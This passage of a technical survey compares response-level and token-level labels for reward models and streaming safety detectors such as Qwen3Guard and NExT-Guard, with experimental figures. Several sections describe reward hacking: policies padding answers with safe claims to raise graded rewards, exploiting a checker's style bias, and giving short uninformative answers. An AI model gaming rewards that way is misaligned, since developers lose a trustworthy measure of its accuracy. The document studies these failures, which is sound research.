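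The checker looks for contradictions rather than missing support, so it accepts claims that the excerpts don't mention. This lets some errors through but also prevents false alarms. When Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Under an all-or-nothing reward, one mistaken rejection would make a perfect response fail.

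Chen and colleagues compared binary RAR with two graded rewards: the share of claims that VeriScore found support for, and a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, all in percent:

| Reward in training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval win rate | Average on ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
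| Overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The ten general tests cover mathematics, code and following instructions, among other abilities. One of them, AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge which of two answers people would prefer. Binary RAR left these abilities roughly intact, while the claim-based reward made answers noticeably less appealing. The reward for overall quality made long answers less accurate, so judging the whole response improves accuracy only if the judge takes accuracy into account.

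Training also left most of the binary model's knowledge intact. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it did as well as before training.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that partial credit is easier to exploit. If a response has ten claims and eight are supported, adding ten safe, obvious claims raises the graded reward from 0.8 to 0.9, while the binary reward stays at 0 until the errors are gone. They found that the model trained on the graded reward did write vaguer text.

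However, both rewards give each response a single number, so the comparison doesn't test rewards placed on tokens or sentences. It also changes several things at once. The claim-based reward penalizes unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, and the researchers stopped that run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 because it was damaging the model's other abilities. Judging the whole response was also not enough without the strict pass or fail, because when the researchers had the same checker rate factuality from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles.

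The advantage disappeared in another team's tests. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each reward to provide baselines for their own method. They scored answers by combining the share of claims that were supported with the number of supported claims. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.63 before training, 65.16 with the claim-based reward and 65.76 with binary RAR. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 61.51, 67.95 and 68.10.

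Luo and colleagues evaluated with VeriScore, which may favor the reward based on it, but that can't explain the whole discrepancy. If 20 correct claims count as complete, the biography figures from Chen and colleagues imply a rise from about 35 to 51 on such a score, while Qwen3-8B's biographies went from 39.90 to 40.05 in the tests by Luo and colleagues. The original gain probably depends on details of the training run.

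Binary RAR also doesn't address omissions. Under its instructions, the checker doesn't count missing information as a factual error, and when the drift penalty was too weak, the policy learned to write short, uninformative answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with a stricter reward, which also fails a response if any sentence is unsupported. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers without such faults rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the answers covered less of the information needed to answer the questions. A judge who reads the whole response can notice omissions, but only if told to look for them.

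### Criteria instead of places

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, usually written for one particular prompt. It divides the judgment by topic instead of by place, so a criterion can ask about something that should be in the response but isn't. In the simplest version, a language model answers yes (cⱼ = 1) or no (cⱼ = 0) to each criterion j, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

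r = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, whose weights in training add up to 5.3. A response that used the right formula and the patient's data but recommended all 780 units without a warning would meet two criteria, with weights of 1.0 and 0.7, and would score 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. An annotator labeling individual tokens could mark the dose as wrong but would have no token to mark for the missing warning.

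The judge can also read the criteria and then give one overall score. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, calls this holistic scoring, as opposed to rubric scoring, where the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. When the verdicts are separate, showing the judge one criterion at a time or the whole list seems to make little difference. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models graded chemistry answers both ways. Each model's accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between the two methods, and neither method was clearly better.

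To test whether rubrics improve training, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical prompts with different rewards. In every case below, GPT-4o-mini gave each response one overall score from 1 to 10, and only the information it received differed. They tested the trained models on 1,000 other prompts from the same benchmark, HealthBench.

| What the judge saw besides the response | HealthBench score |
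|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Adding a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points. Having a stronger model write the rubrics doesn't fully explain the gain, since the score was 32.7% in a similar run where GPT-4o-mini both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. But HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which favors policies trained on them. In the main experiments, the relative gain over a plain overall score was up to 31% on HealthBench but only up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Since the judge gave a single score in all five cases, the benefit came from telling the judge what to look for, not from splitting the score.

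Wang and colleagues used rubrics to deal with omissions. Each rubric lists points an answer must cover and others it may cover. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained with different rewards. An answer is "fully grounded" if it has no unsupported or contradicted sentences, and coverage runs from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Fully grounded | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
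| Fully grounded or not | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mostly both, added together | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The two simple rewards push the model in opposite directions, as the separate reward models in Fine-Grained RLHF did. Training with the mixed reward (50% grounding, 40% coverage and 10% comparison with the original model's answer) improved the model in both respects. Designers again choose the weights, as well as the points in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the total score as a proxy for quality.

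### When almost every long answer fails

Obeso and colleagues object that labelling a long response as correct or incorrect is no longer enough, because it mixes true and false claims. In the earlier example of 50 sentences with a 4% error rate, 87% of responses contain at least one error, so they are all labelled incorrect. This can stop GRPO from learning altogether, because if all the responses to a prompt fail, each has an advantage of zero. *SEVA* (2026), which trains models to check claims against sources, calls this advantage collapse.

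This problem gets worse as responses get longer. With eight independent responses of 50 sentences each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.87^8, or about 67%. A single pass in eight also gives a strong signal, because the passing response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. But at 200 sentences, only about one group in 440 would contain a pass.

Supporters of response-level labels can reply that this problem is specific to pass-or-fail labels. An annotator can still prefer one of two faulty answers, and a rubric can give them different scores. Some theorists have also proved that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't require much more data than learning from steps. *SEVA* avoids the collapse with a process reward that has several levels, but part of the variation in that reward comes from formatting errors, which occur in about 28% of responses.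 Different scores guarantee that the policy is updated, but the update may not teach it anything useful.

A policy may also learn habits from easier prompts and apply them to harder ones. After training with binary RAR, the biographies in Chen and colleagues' tests contained about five wrong claims each, down from about 21, though a strict checker would probably still fail most of them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, the share of fully grounded answers stayed near zero under every reward when the models wrote biographies without sources. They attribute this to the small models' lack of knowledge, which finer labels would not fix either.

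### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A response can also pass by luck. *SEVA* makes this objection to binary rewards for checking claims, where a model can guess the verdict without reading the source properly.

Rewarding whole responses can reinforce lucky guesses, but repeated sampling partly corrects for this. Suppose half of a policy's responses use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are guesses that are right 25% of the time. The average reward is 0.575. A lucky guess beats that average by 0.425, so training wrongly makes it more likely. But guesses fall short of the average by 0.325 on average, and sound responses exceed it by the same amount, so the policy shifts towards sound reasoning over many samples, though this requires extra sampling.

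A response-level label also doesn't have to depend on the outcome alone. The judge can read the reasoning, and the rubric for the bicarbonate question includes a criterion for showing the calculation. Rewarding reasoning separately has a drawback, though. *SEVA* gives 0.63 out of 1 to a response with good reasoning and the wrong verdict, which is little use to someone who acts on the verdict. A harder problem is that outcome labels will never count against a flawed method that gives the right result on every training problem, however many problems there are.

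## The case for deriving local signals from whole-response labels

One failed response gives little information about which of its sentences are wrong, but many failed responses together can help locate a false claim without anyone labeling individual sentences. Take the earlier example of responses with 50 sentences, each wrong with probability 0.04. A response that contains a given false sentence always fails, while a response that gets that sentence right still fails 86.5% of the time because of errors in the other 49. Suppose 21 responses make the same claim and all 21 fail. If the claim were true, that would happen less than 5% of the time, so the claim is probably false.

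Researchers who hold the third view leave this search to an algorithm. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that most public safety datasets label responses, not tokens, so these researchers have plenty of data. But long responses rarely repeat each other exactly. Every method therefore needs something besides the labels, such as extra samples or a model that can already check text, and the local signal is only as good as that addition.

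### Continuing from every step

The most direct method is to restart the response from different points. If a model usually reaches the right answer when it continues from step 2 but rarely when it continues from step 3, then step 3 is probably wrong. Math-Shepherd (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used these continuations, called rollouts, to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human annotators. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. The step counts as good if at least one answer matches. A softer version uses the share of matching answers as the label.

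Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and travels 150 km at 60 km/h, and the question is when it arrives. The right answer is 12:10. Eight rollouts from each step of a faulty solution might come out like this:

| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Label if one is enough | Label from the share | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time is distance divided by speed. | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | yes |
| 2. 150 / 60 = 2.5 hours. | 8 | 1 | 1 | yes |
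| 3. 2.5 hours is 2 hours 50 minutes. | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | no |
| 4. 9:40 plus 2:50 is 12:30. | 0 | 0 | 0 | the sum is, the time isn't |

Six of the continuations from step 3 keep the mistaken 2:50, but two fix it. If one success is enough for a step to pass, step 3 passes and the error appears to be in step 4, where the addition is correct.

Rollouts therefore measure a step's value, the chance of success from there on, rather than its correctness. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also raises this objection. The value depends on the model, so one that is better at catching its own mistakes would give step 3 a higher score, although the step would be just as wrong. A correct step can also get a low score if the rest of the problem is hard.

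If a step counts as correct whenever at least one rollout from it succeeds, adding rollouts makes wrong steps more likely to pass. If a model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, and with 64 rollouts it is 99.9%. More rollouts do help with hard but correct steps. If the model succeeds from such a step 20% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with a probability of 17%, while 64 would almost never all fail. Using the share of rollouts that succeed avoids passing a wrong step because of one lucky rollout, but someone still has to decide how low a share counts as an error.

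The practical effect appears in results on ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find faulty steps and also includes correct solutions. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that flags errors in nearly every solution scores badly. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9, about half the score of the same base model trained on human step labels. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 62.5 on grade-school problems but only 7.7 on the hardest set.

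This is a defect when showing a student where the mistake is, but not when deciding which half-finished solution to extend, because the chance of success is the right quantity for that decision.

### Where a harmful answer begins

Rollouts can also locate the point at which a response becomes unsafe. The Qwen team at Alibaba needed such labels for a streaming detector, which checks each token as it appears and can stop a response partway through. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the team made them:

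1. Start with a response labelled "unsafe" or "controversial" as a whole.
2. For each token, take the text up to that point and have several language models continue it.
3. Run a whole-response detector on every completed text. The token passes this test if at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial. With eight rollouts, that means at least seven.
4. Have a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, read only the text so far and judge whether it is already unsafe.
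5. The first token that meets both conditions is the boundary. It and all later tokens take the response's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

The team chose 85% because it matched human judgments well in pilot experiments. They added the fourth step because rollouts alone can overestimate the risk. The words "Here are the instructions" are harmless in themselves, but after a dangerous question, nearly every continuation of them may be harmful. As in mathematics, what a text contains can differ from what is likely to follow it.

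The fourth step corrects for that, but it is a local judgment by another model, so the token labels don't come from response labels alone. Much of the information about which tokens to label may come from the large model.

To test the finished detector, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 responses. In nearly 86% of them, the first token the detector flagged was in that sentence. The team had dropped responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the test covered the clearer cases. The largest version of this detector was one of the two that stopped too early in the test by Fang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because a token can be in the right sentence and still come before the harmful words.

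### Training on the highest score

Rollouts take a lot of computation, and training with a suitable loss function can sometimes locate the tokens responsible for a label without them. The usual framework is multiple-instance learning, in which the training data consist of labelled groups of items, called bags. A bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item and negative otherwise. For a detector, the response is the bag and its tokens are the items. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses this framework to find the words that make a statement true or false.

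This suggests training the highest token score against the response label y:

L = BCE(y, max pₜ).

A harmful response then needs one high score, and a safe response needs all its scores to be low. Write zₜ for the raw score of token t before the sigmoid function turns it into the probability pₜ. The gradient of the loss with respect to zₜ is

- pₜ − y for the token with the highest score
- 0 for every other token.

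Suppose the tokens of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.28. The gradient for the second token is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, so training raises its score. The other three get no direct signal, though their scores may still change because all tokens share the network's parameters. If the second token is a comma, training has raised the harmfulness score for commas, and a comma is more likely to have the highest score next time.

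Training on safe responses corrects some of these mistakes. If a comma scores highest in a safe response, training lowers its score, and since commas are common in both safe and harmful responses, the error doesn't last. The correction is weaker for harmless text that appears mostly in harmful responses, such as an eager opening like "Sure, here's how". The response labels do little to teach the detector to score the dangerous instructions that follow higher than the opening.

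Copying the response label to every token gives each one a signal from the start, but in a harmful response most of those signals are wrong. Training therefore often begins with a loss on every token and gradually shifts to a loss on only the highest-scoring token, as Obeso and colleagues did within each entity. By then the scores are no longer random, so the highest-scoring token is more likely to be relevant.

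Streaming detectors can't use the maximum over the whole response, because they have to decide before it is complete. A common substitute is the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. With a weight ω that rises from 0 to 1 during training, the prediction at token t is

(1 − ω) pₜ + ω max over s ≤ t of pₛ.

Once one token has scored high, later tokens no longer need to. But if the loss covers every position of a harmful response, it still pushes up the highest score among the harmless opening words, because no token before them has scored high. This encourages early warnings but also false alarms.

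The maximum can also link two predictions instead of a prediction and a label. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), one part of the detector scores each token, and another classifies the whole response from its last token. An extra loss term keeps them consistent, so that at least one token should score high if the second part classifies the response as harmful, and none should if it classifies the response as safe. The detector also has a separate loss on token labels, so it only partly belongs to the third view.

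### Letting more than one token count

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deal with the single-token problem by training twice. They first fit a multiple-instance classifier to whole statements. They then label the highest-scoring tokens in the positive statements as positive and all other tokens as negative, and train an ordinary classifier on these new labels. The method requires choosing what share of tokens to label positive, which amounts to guessing how common relevant tokens are.

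Knowing the form of a text can help narrow down which tokens a whole-response label applies to. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can make the statement true or false, so only tokens in the last part can be labelled positive. This works for short statements with a fixed form, but most long responses don't have one.

Another option is to replace the maximum with a weighted average. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) trains detectors for models that handle both images and text. Its classifier gives the internal representation hₜ of each token a weight aₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and classifies the response from Σₜ aₜhₜ. Every token with a nonzero weight now gets some gradient. A penalty concentrates the weight on a few tokens, so that averaging doesn't dilute the signal from the harmful ones. But the loss doesn't compare the weights with the location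 of the harm, so a classifier could label the response correctly with its weight on the wrong words.

Wei and colleagues start from copied labels and refine them. In the first pass through the data, every token of a harmful response has the target 1. Before each later pass, they look at how the detector's score rose over the course of the response in the previous one. They keep only the increases, divide them by their total, and add them up from left to right. This gives a curve cₜ that climbs to 1, and the new target is

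qₜ = β + (1 − β) cₜ,

where β falls from 1 to 0 over the first four of five passes. Suppose the scores were 0.08, 0.08, 0.16, 0.72 and 0.80, counting from 0. The curve is then 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1. With β at 0.5, the first target is 0.55 and the last is 1. With β at 0, the targets equal the curve, and most of the rise is at the fourth token.

The researchers compared this with keeping the copied labels throughout. They counted a response as flagged if the detector's score crossed 0.5 at any point. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful responses that the detector flags).

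| Training targets | F1 | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response label on every token | 87.68 | 137 | 10 |
| Refined targets from the second pass on | 93.10 | 40 | 34 |
| Gradual change to refined targets | 93.57 | 38 | 31 |

The refined targets cut false alarms by almost three quarters but tripled the number of missed responses. Copied labels raise the scores of harmless openings, so with those labels a threshold above 0.5 might have closed part of the gap. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and it measured only whether the detector flagged a response, not whether it flagged the right part. Since the refined targets come from the detector's own scores, a detector that reacts to the wrong phrase would learn to react to it more strongly.

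### Splitting one reward into many

Reward models allow a different approach, in which the total reward is a sum by construction. ImplicitPRM, from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses two language models, a starting model π₀ and a copy π that is trained on outcome labels. The reward for a response y is

R(y) = β Σₜ log( π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

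Training fits σ(R) to the label for the whole response, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each token's term in the sum then serves as its reward, and a step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. In the Suez answer, suppose π₀ gives "65" a probability of 0.30 after "19", and training lowers it to 0.06. The token's reward is β log(0.06 / 0.30), or −1.61β. A token whose probability hasn't changed gets 0.

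The labels constrain only the total, so it isn't obvious why the individual terms should mean anything. A short calculation gives them a meaning. Take the beginning of a response and average e^(R/β) over all the ways π₀ could finish it:

Σ π₀(rest | beginning) × π(beginning, rest) / π₀(beginning, rest) = π(beginning) / π₀(beginning).

The logarithm of the right-hand side, times β, is the sum of the token rewards so far. This running total is therefore a kind of average of the final reward over all possible continuations, with more weight on those with higher rewards. It works like an unlimited number of rollouts without having to sample them, and it shares their limitation of measuring only how well the response is likely to turn out. The calculation holds for any two models, however badly they are trained, so it guarantees that the token rewards are consistent with the reward for the whole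 response, but not that the whole-response reward is correct.

When Fan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ImplicitPRM, it scored 26.7 on ProcessBench with 3,200 labelled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. Without this training, the same model scored 63.8 when asked to check each step. Fan and colleagues were testing a rival method, but they used the same base model for both. ImplicitPRM was a little more useful for choosing among eight solutions. It picked a correct one for 68.8% of problems, compared with 67.8% for taking the most common answer.

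Preferences between responses can be split too. Some researchers read token rewards from a model trained with DPO, while Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, argue that a single token often has too little meaning to score. As in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the reward for a sentence is the change in the score when it joins the text, but here the whole response gets a weighted sum:

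R = Σᵢ wᵢ [ r(x, s₁ … sᵢ) − r(x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) ].

Qiu and colleagues train this sum on ordinary preference pairs. With equal weights, the sum reduces to a response-level model, so they have the network learn the weights. Their method aims to give more weight to sentences at which the text so far is close in meaning to the full response. This assumes that those sentences drive the preference, which may not hold when one bad sentence in the middle of a response determines it.

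On RewardBench, a test in which reward models choose the better of two responses, the sentence-level model averaged 80.72% accuracy, compared with 78.00% for a response-level model trained on the same data and 76.37% for a token-level one. About two thirds of the gain over the response-level model came from the reasoning category, and almost none came from the safety category.

The researchers then trained policies against these reward models and had another language model compare the answers. The policy trained with sentence rewards beat the one trained with response rewards in 58.5% of comparisons, but only 51.4% after correcting for length. Giving each reward at its own sentence did slightly better than giving their sum at the end of the response, winning 53.4% of comparisons after the same correction. With 805 prompts, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

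The difference was larger when they used changes in the ordinary response-level model's score as sentence rewards. The resulting policy lost to theirs in 76.5% of comparisons, almost as often as a policy with no reinforcement learning (79.1%). This fits Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models can hardly judge a half-finished response. Deriving local scores from response labels seems to require a model trained to produce them.

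### Rewarding only the verdict

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, derives step labels from a language model's existing ability to check a solution in writing. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, thinks it through, labels each step as correct or incorrect, and then judges whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if that final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and nobody checks the step labels.

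GRPO then applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in an attempt. If six of eight attempts reach the right verdict, the mean reward is 0.75, so the six each get an advantage of +0.25 and the other two get −0.75. An attempt that finds the actual mistake is more likely to reach the right verdict than one that overlooks it, so training makes careful checking more common and improves the step labels as a by-product.

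The table gives ProcessBench scores for two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model, with a much larger PRM for comparison.

| Model | Labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| The same with SCAN | step labels from rollouts | 61.7 |
| The same with TIPS | 3,200 verdicts | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 60.3 |
| The same with TIPS | 3,200 verdicts | 85.2 |
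| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | rollouts and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |

Ordinary training on solving problems left the Instruct version at 62.8, so the gain doesn't come from getting better at mathematics in general. Writing out the reasoning seems to be essential, since a variant that gave its labels without writing it out first gained only 0.7 points. Two people with doctoral-level training checked 60 cases from the Instruct version. It had found the right step in 47 of them, and in 38 it had also explained the error correctly.

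Fan and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true verdict, h the model's internal state before it starts writing, and Pₑ its error rate on verdicts. Then

I(Z; Y | h) ≥ H(D | h) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, h).

The left side is how much information the reasoning contains about the steps. This amount must be large if the verdict is hard to guess in advance, the model usually gets the verdict right, and the steps largely determine it. For example, if the three terms on the right are 0.9, 0.47 and 0.1 bits, the reasoning contains at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

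This is a weak guarantee. A verdict is either yes or no, so the bound can't exceed one bit, while identifying the first error among ten steps, or determining that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. Reasoning that showed only that a mistake existed somewhere would satisfy the theorem. The evidence that TIPS locates errors comes from the experiments.

In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verdict accuracy rose quickly, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think the model learned to predict that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving on both measures, so TIPS seems to strengthen an existing tendency to check steps.

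The gains were also smaller outside mathematics. On a test using records of AI agents working with tools, TIPS raised the rate at which each of three models found the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to between 45% and 49%. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, which may leave no wrong step to find, and deriving labels by algorithm doesn't solve that problem.

Getting better at locating errors doesn't necessarily make a model much better at choosing among finished solutions. The trained Thinking model picked a correct solution for 73.3% of problems, compared with 72.8% before training.

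### Reading a detector that already exists

A detector trained on whole responses may already represent the harmful part internally, even if it outputs only one verdict at the end. NExT-Guard (Fang et al.) is designed to extract this information without further training the detector. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Some features correspond to recognizable topics, such as violence.

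The response labels serve only to choose among the features. For each response, Fang and colleagues record the highest activation of every feature over all tokens. They then give feature j the score

sⱼ = (mean in unsafe responses − mean in safe ones) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

A feature that averages 3.0 in unsafe responses and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.25, scores (3.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.25) = 2. The researchers typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. While a model is writing, the system calculates the risk at each token by multiplying each of these features' activations by the feature's score and adding the results. It stops the response when the risk crosses a threshold.

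Taking the highest activation assumes, as multiple-instance learning does, that the harm is concentrated in a few tokens. It also favours long responses, which have more chances to produce a high value. If the safe examples are mostly short refusals, a feature could score well partly because it is common in long texts.

The table shows F1 on three sets of responses for NExT-Guard and for the best detector trained on token labels, the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard.

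| Test set | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| Average | 84.3 | 77.0 |

NExT-Guard's whole lead comes from SafeRLHF. On the other two sets, it averages 82.05 and Qwen3Guard averages 83.65. Qwen3Guard's handling of its "controversial" label explains only a little of the difference on SafeRLHF. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists the same model at 67.6 on that set when controversial content counts as unsafe, which is still 21 points behind NExT-Guard.

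NExT-Guard also scored far above the detector whose activations it reads, which reached 63.2 on SafeRLHF after seeing each complete response. Datasets differ in what they count as unsafe, and Fang and colleagues chose NExT-Guard's features using examples from public safety benchmarks, so it may have scored higher because those features fit SafeRLHF's definition better. A better fit would help a developer with a particular safety policy, but it has little to do with finding the harmful tokens.

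The evidence on location is more direct. In the 300 responses that people had marked, NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed much like the places where the harm began. Early and late errors can balance out, so this doesn't prove a match in each response, but the two token-trained detectors' stopping points lacked even this overall similarity. The method also worked on Qwen3-8B, a general language model not trained as a safety detector, with F1 scores of about 80 to 85 using features from the middle or late layers. Much of the relevant information therefore seems to come from ordinary language training, and the response labels seem only to help find it.

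The Qwen team had derived its token labels from response labels, using rollouts and a judge, so the comparison is between two ways of getting local signals from whole-response labels. Fang and colleagues present the result as a case against training on token labels, but it doesn't show how either method would do against a detector trained on spans that people had marked.

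## What each kind of label costs, by hand and by machine

Deriving local signals from response labels avoids paying people to mark spans. This saves little when a person already has to read closely to judge the whole response, since marking the faults as well adds little to the cost. It saves much more when a quick look or a program is enough to judge the response, because span labels are then far more expensive than response labels.

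### When people have to read closely anyway

CH-Wang and colleagues timed annotators as they judged long answers to demanding questions. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose the better of two answers. When they also highlighted what they liked and disliked in both and ticked their reasons, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. Either way they had to read the question and both answers, and a person who can say which answer is better has usually already noticed the faults.

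The extra 36 seconds covered about ten highlights, or 3.5 seconds each. That seems too little time to select a phrase and tick several reasons, so marking the faults may also have sped up the final choice.

At these speeds, annotators can complete about 859 plain comparisons in 100 hours, or 791 with spans. Collecting spans therefore means 68 fewer comparisons but adds about 7,400 disliked passages. Once a model has turned the disliked spans into edits, each annotated pair can yield an average of 10.4 preference pairs for training. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, since some may teach a model more than others. A safer conclusion is that spans are worth the extra time if they make an annotated pair at least 9% more useful.

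Wu and colleagues also report equal costs. Their workers needed about six minutes per question for either kind of feedback and earned about $1.65. But in that time they either compared four answers, which gives six pairs, or marked the errors in a single answer. Per answer, the span task took four times as long. It also included pointing out missing information and rewriting the answer to fix every error, so the marks alone would have cost less. The six pairs are partly redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, the label that A beats C adds little information. The equal times therefore show only that these two tasks cost the same, not that a span label and a preference do.

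### Highlighting the reasons for a verdict

The idea of asking annotators for their evidence goes back at least to *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). Annotators judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and highlighted the phrases, called rationales, that supported their verdict. Two paid students and two of the researchers did the timed work. The times below are in seconds per kilobyte of text.

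| Annotator | Verdict only | Verdict and rationales | Ratio | Rationales per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Student 2 | 7 | 30 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Researcher 1 | 9 | 17 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Researcher 2 | 25 | 61 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators. Student 2's ratio was much higher because this student gave plain verdicts very quickly and marked twice as many phrases as student 1. The overhead is larger than in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, probably because a reader can often tell whether a review is positive by skimming it. All four were still faster doing both jobs at once than doing them separately.

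To use the rationales, Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each training review with one rationale deleted. They then required a linear classifier to be less sure of its verdict on the copy than on the original:

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ.

Here x records which words occur in the review and v which words occur in the copy. The classifier learns the weights w, y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is the required gap. If an annotator highlighted "the romance was enchanting" in a positive review, deleting that phrase has to lower the score, which pushes up the weights of its words. The rest of the review stays in the training data and is useful, since a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed.

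This is how accuracy depended on the number of training reviews and the share with rationales:

| Training reviews | No rationales | Rationales on half | Rationales on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

If highlighting doubles the time, labeling 800 reviews with rationales takes as long as labeling 1,600 without. The classifier does slightly better with the rationales (89.3% against 88.5%), but the difference is less than two of the 200 test reviews, so the two results are best treated as tied. At student 2's ratio, the same time would cover only about 360 reviews with rationales, and plain verdicts might well train the better classifier.

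The case for rationales is stronger once a developer has plenty of labelled reviews. By then, adding more reviews was bringing less and less benefit, while adding rationales to all 1,600 raised accuracy by 3.7 points. Highlighting only half of them achieved most of that gain in three quarters of the time. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit, because one of the researchers highlighted all the training reviews and already knew the right verdicts. The classifier also started with no information about English, whereas a modern language model needs less help to classify "enchanting" as praise.

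### Experts and automatic checks

Assigning categories to errors adds to the expense of span labels. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of evaluating translations. In the first, which typically took 34 seconds per passage, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage an overall score. In the second, which took 49 seconds, they gave no overall score but assigned every error to a category, such as terminology or style. Categorizing errors requires specially trained annotators, who earned twice the hourly wage, so this method cost nearly three times as much per passage. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that it can cost up to about ten times as much as an overall score alone, but they had no timings for annotators who gave only a score.

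Difficult mathematics takes the most work to label. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts check every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the annotators had advanced degrees in mathematics. With three rounds of review, checking the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step.

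| Task | Time per item | Items in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in a translated passage and score it | 34 seconds | 10,600 |
| Mark errors in a translated passage and classify each one | 49 seconds | 7,300 |
| Mark errors in one long answer and rewrite it | 6 minutes | 1,000 |
| Compare two long answers | 419 seconds | 859 |
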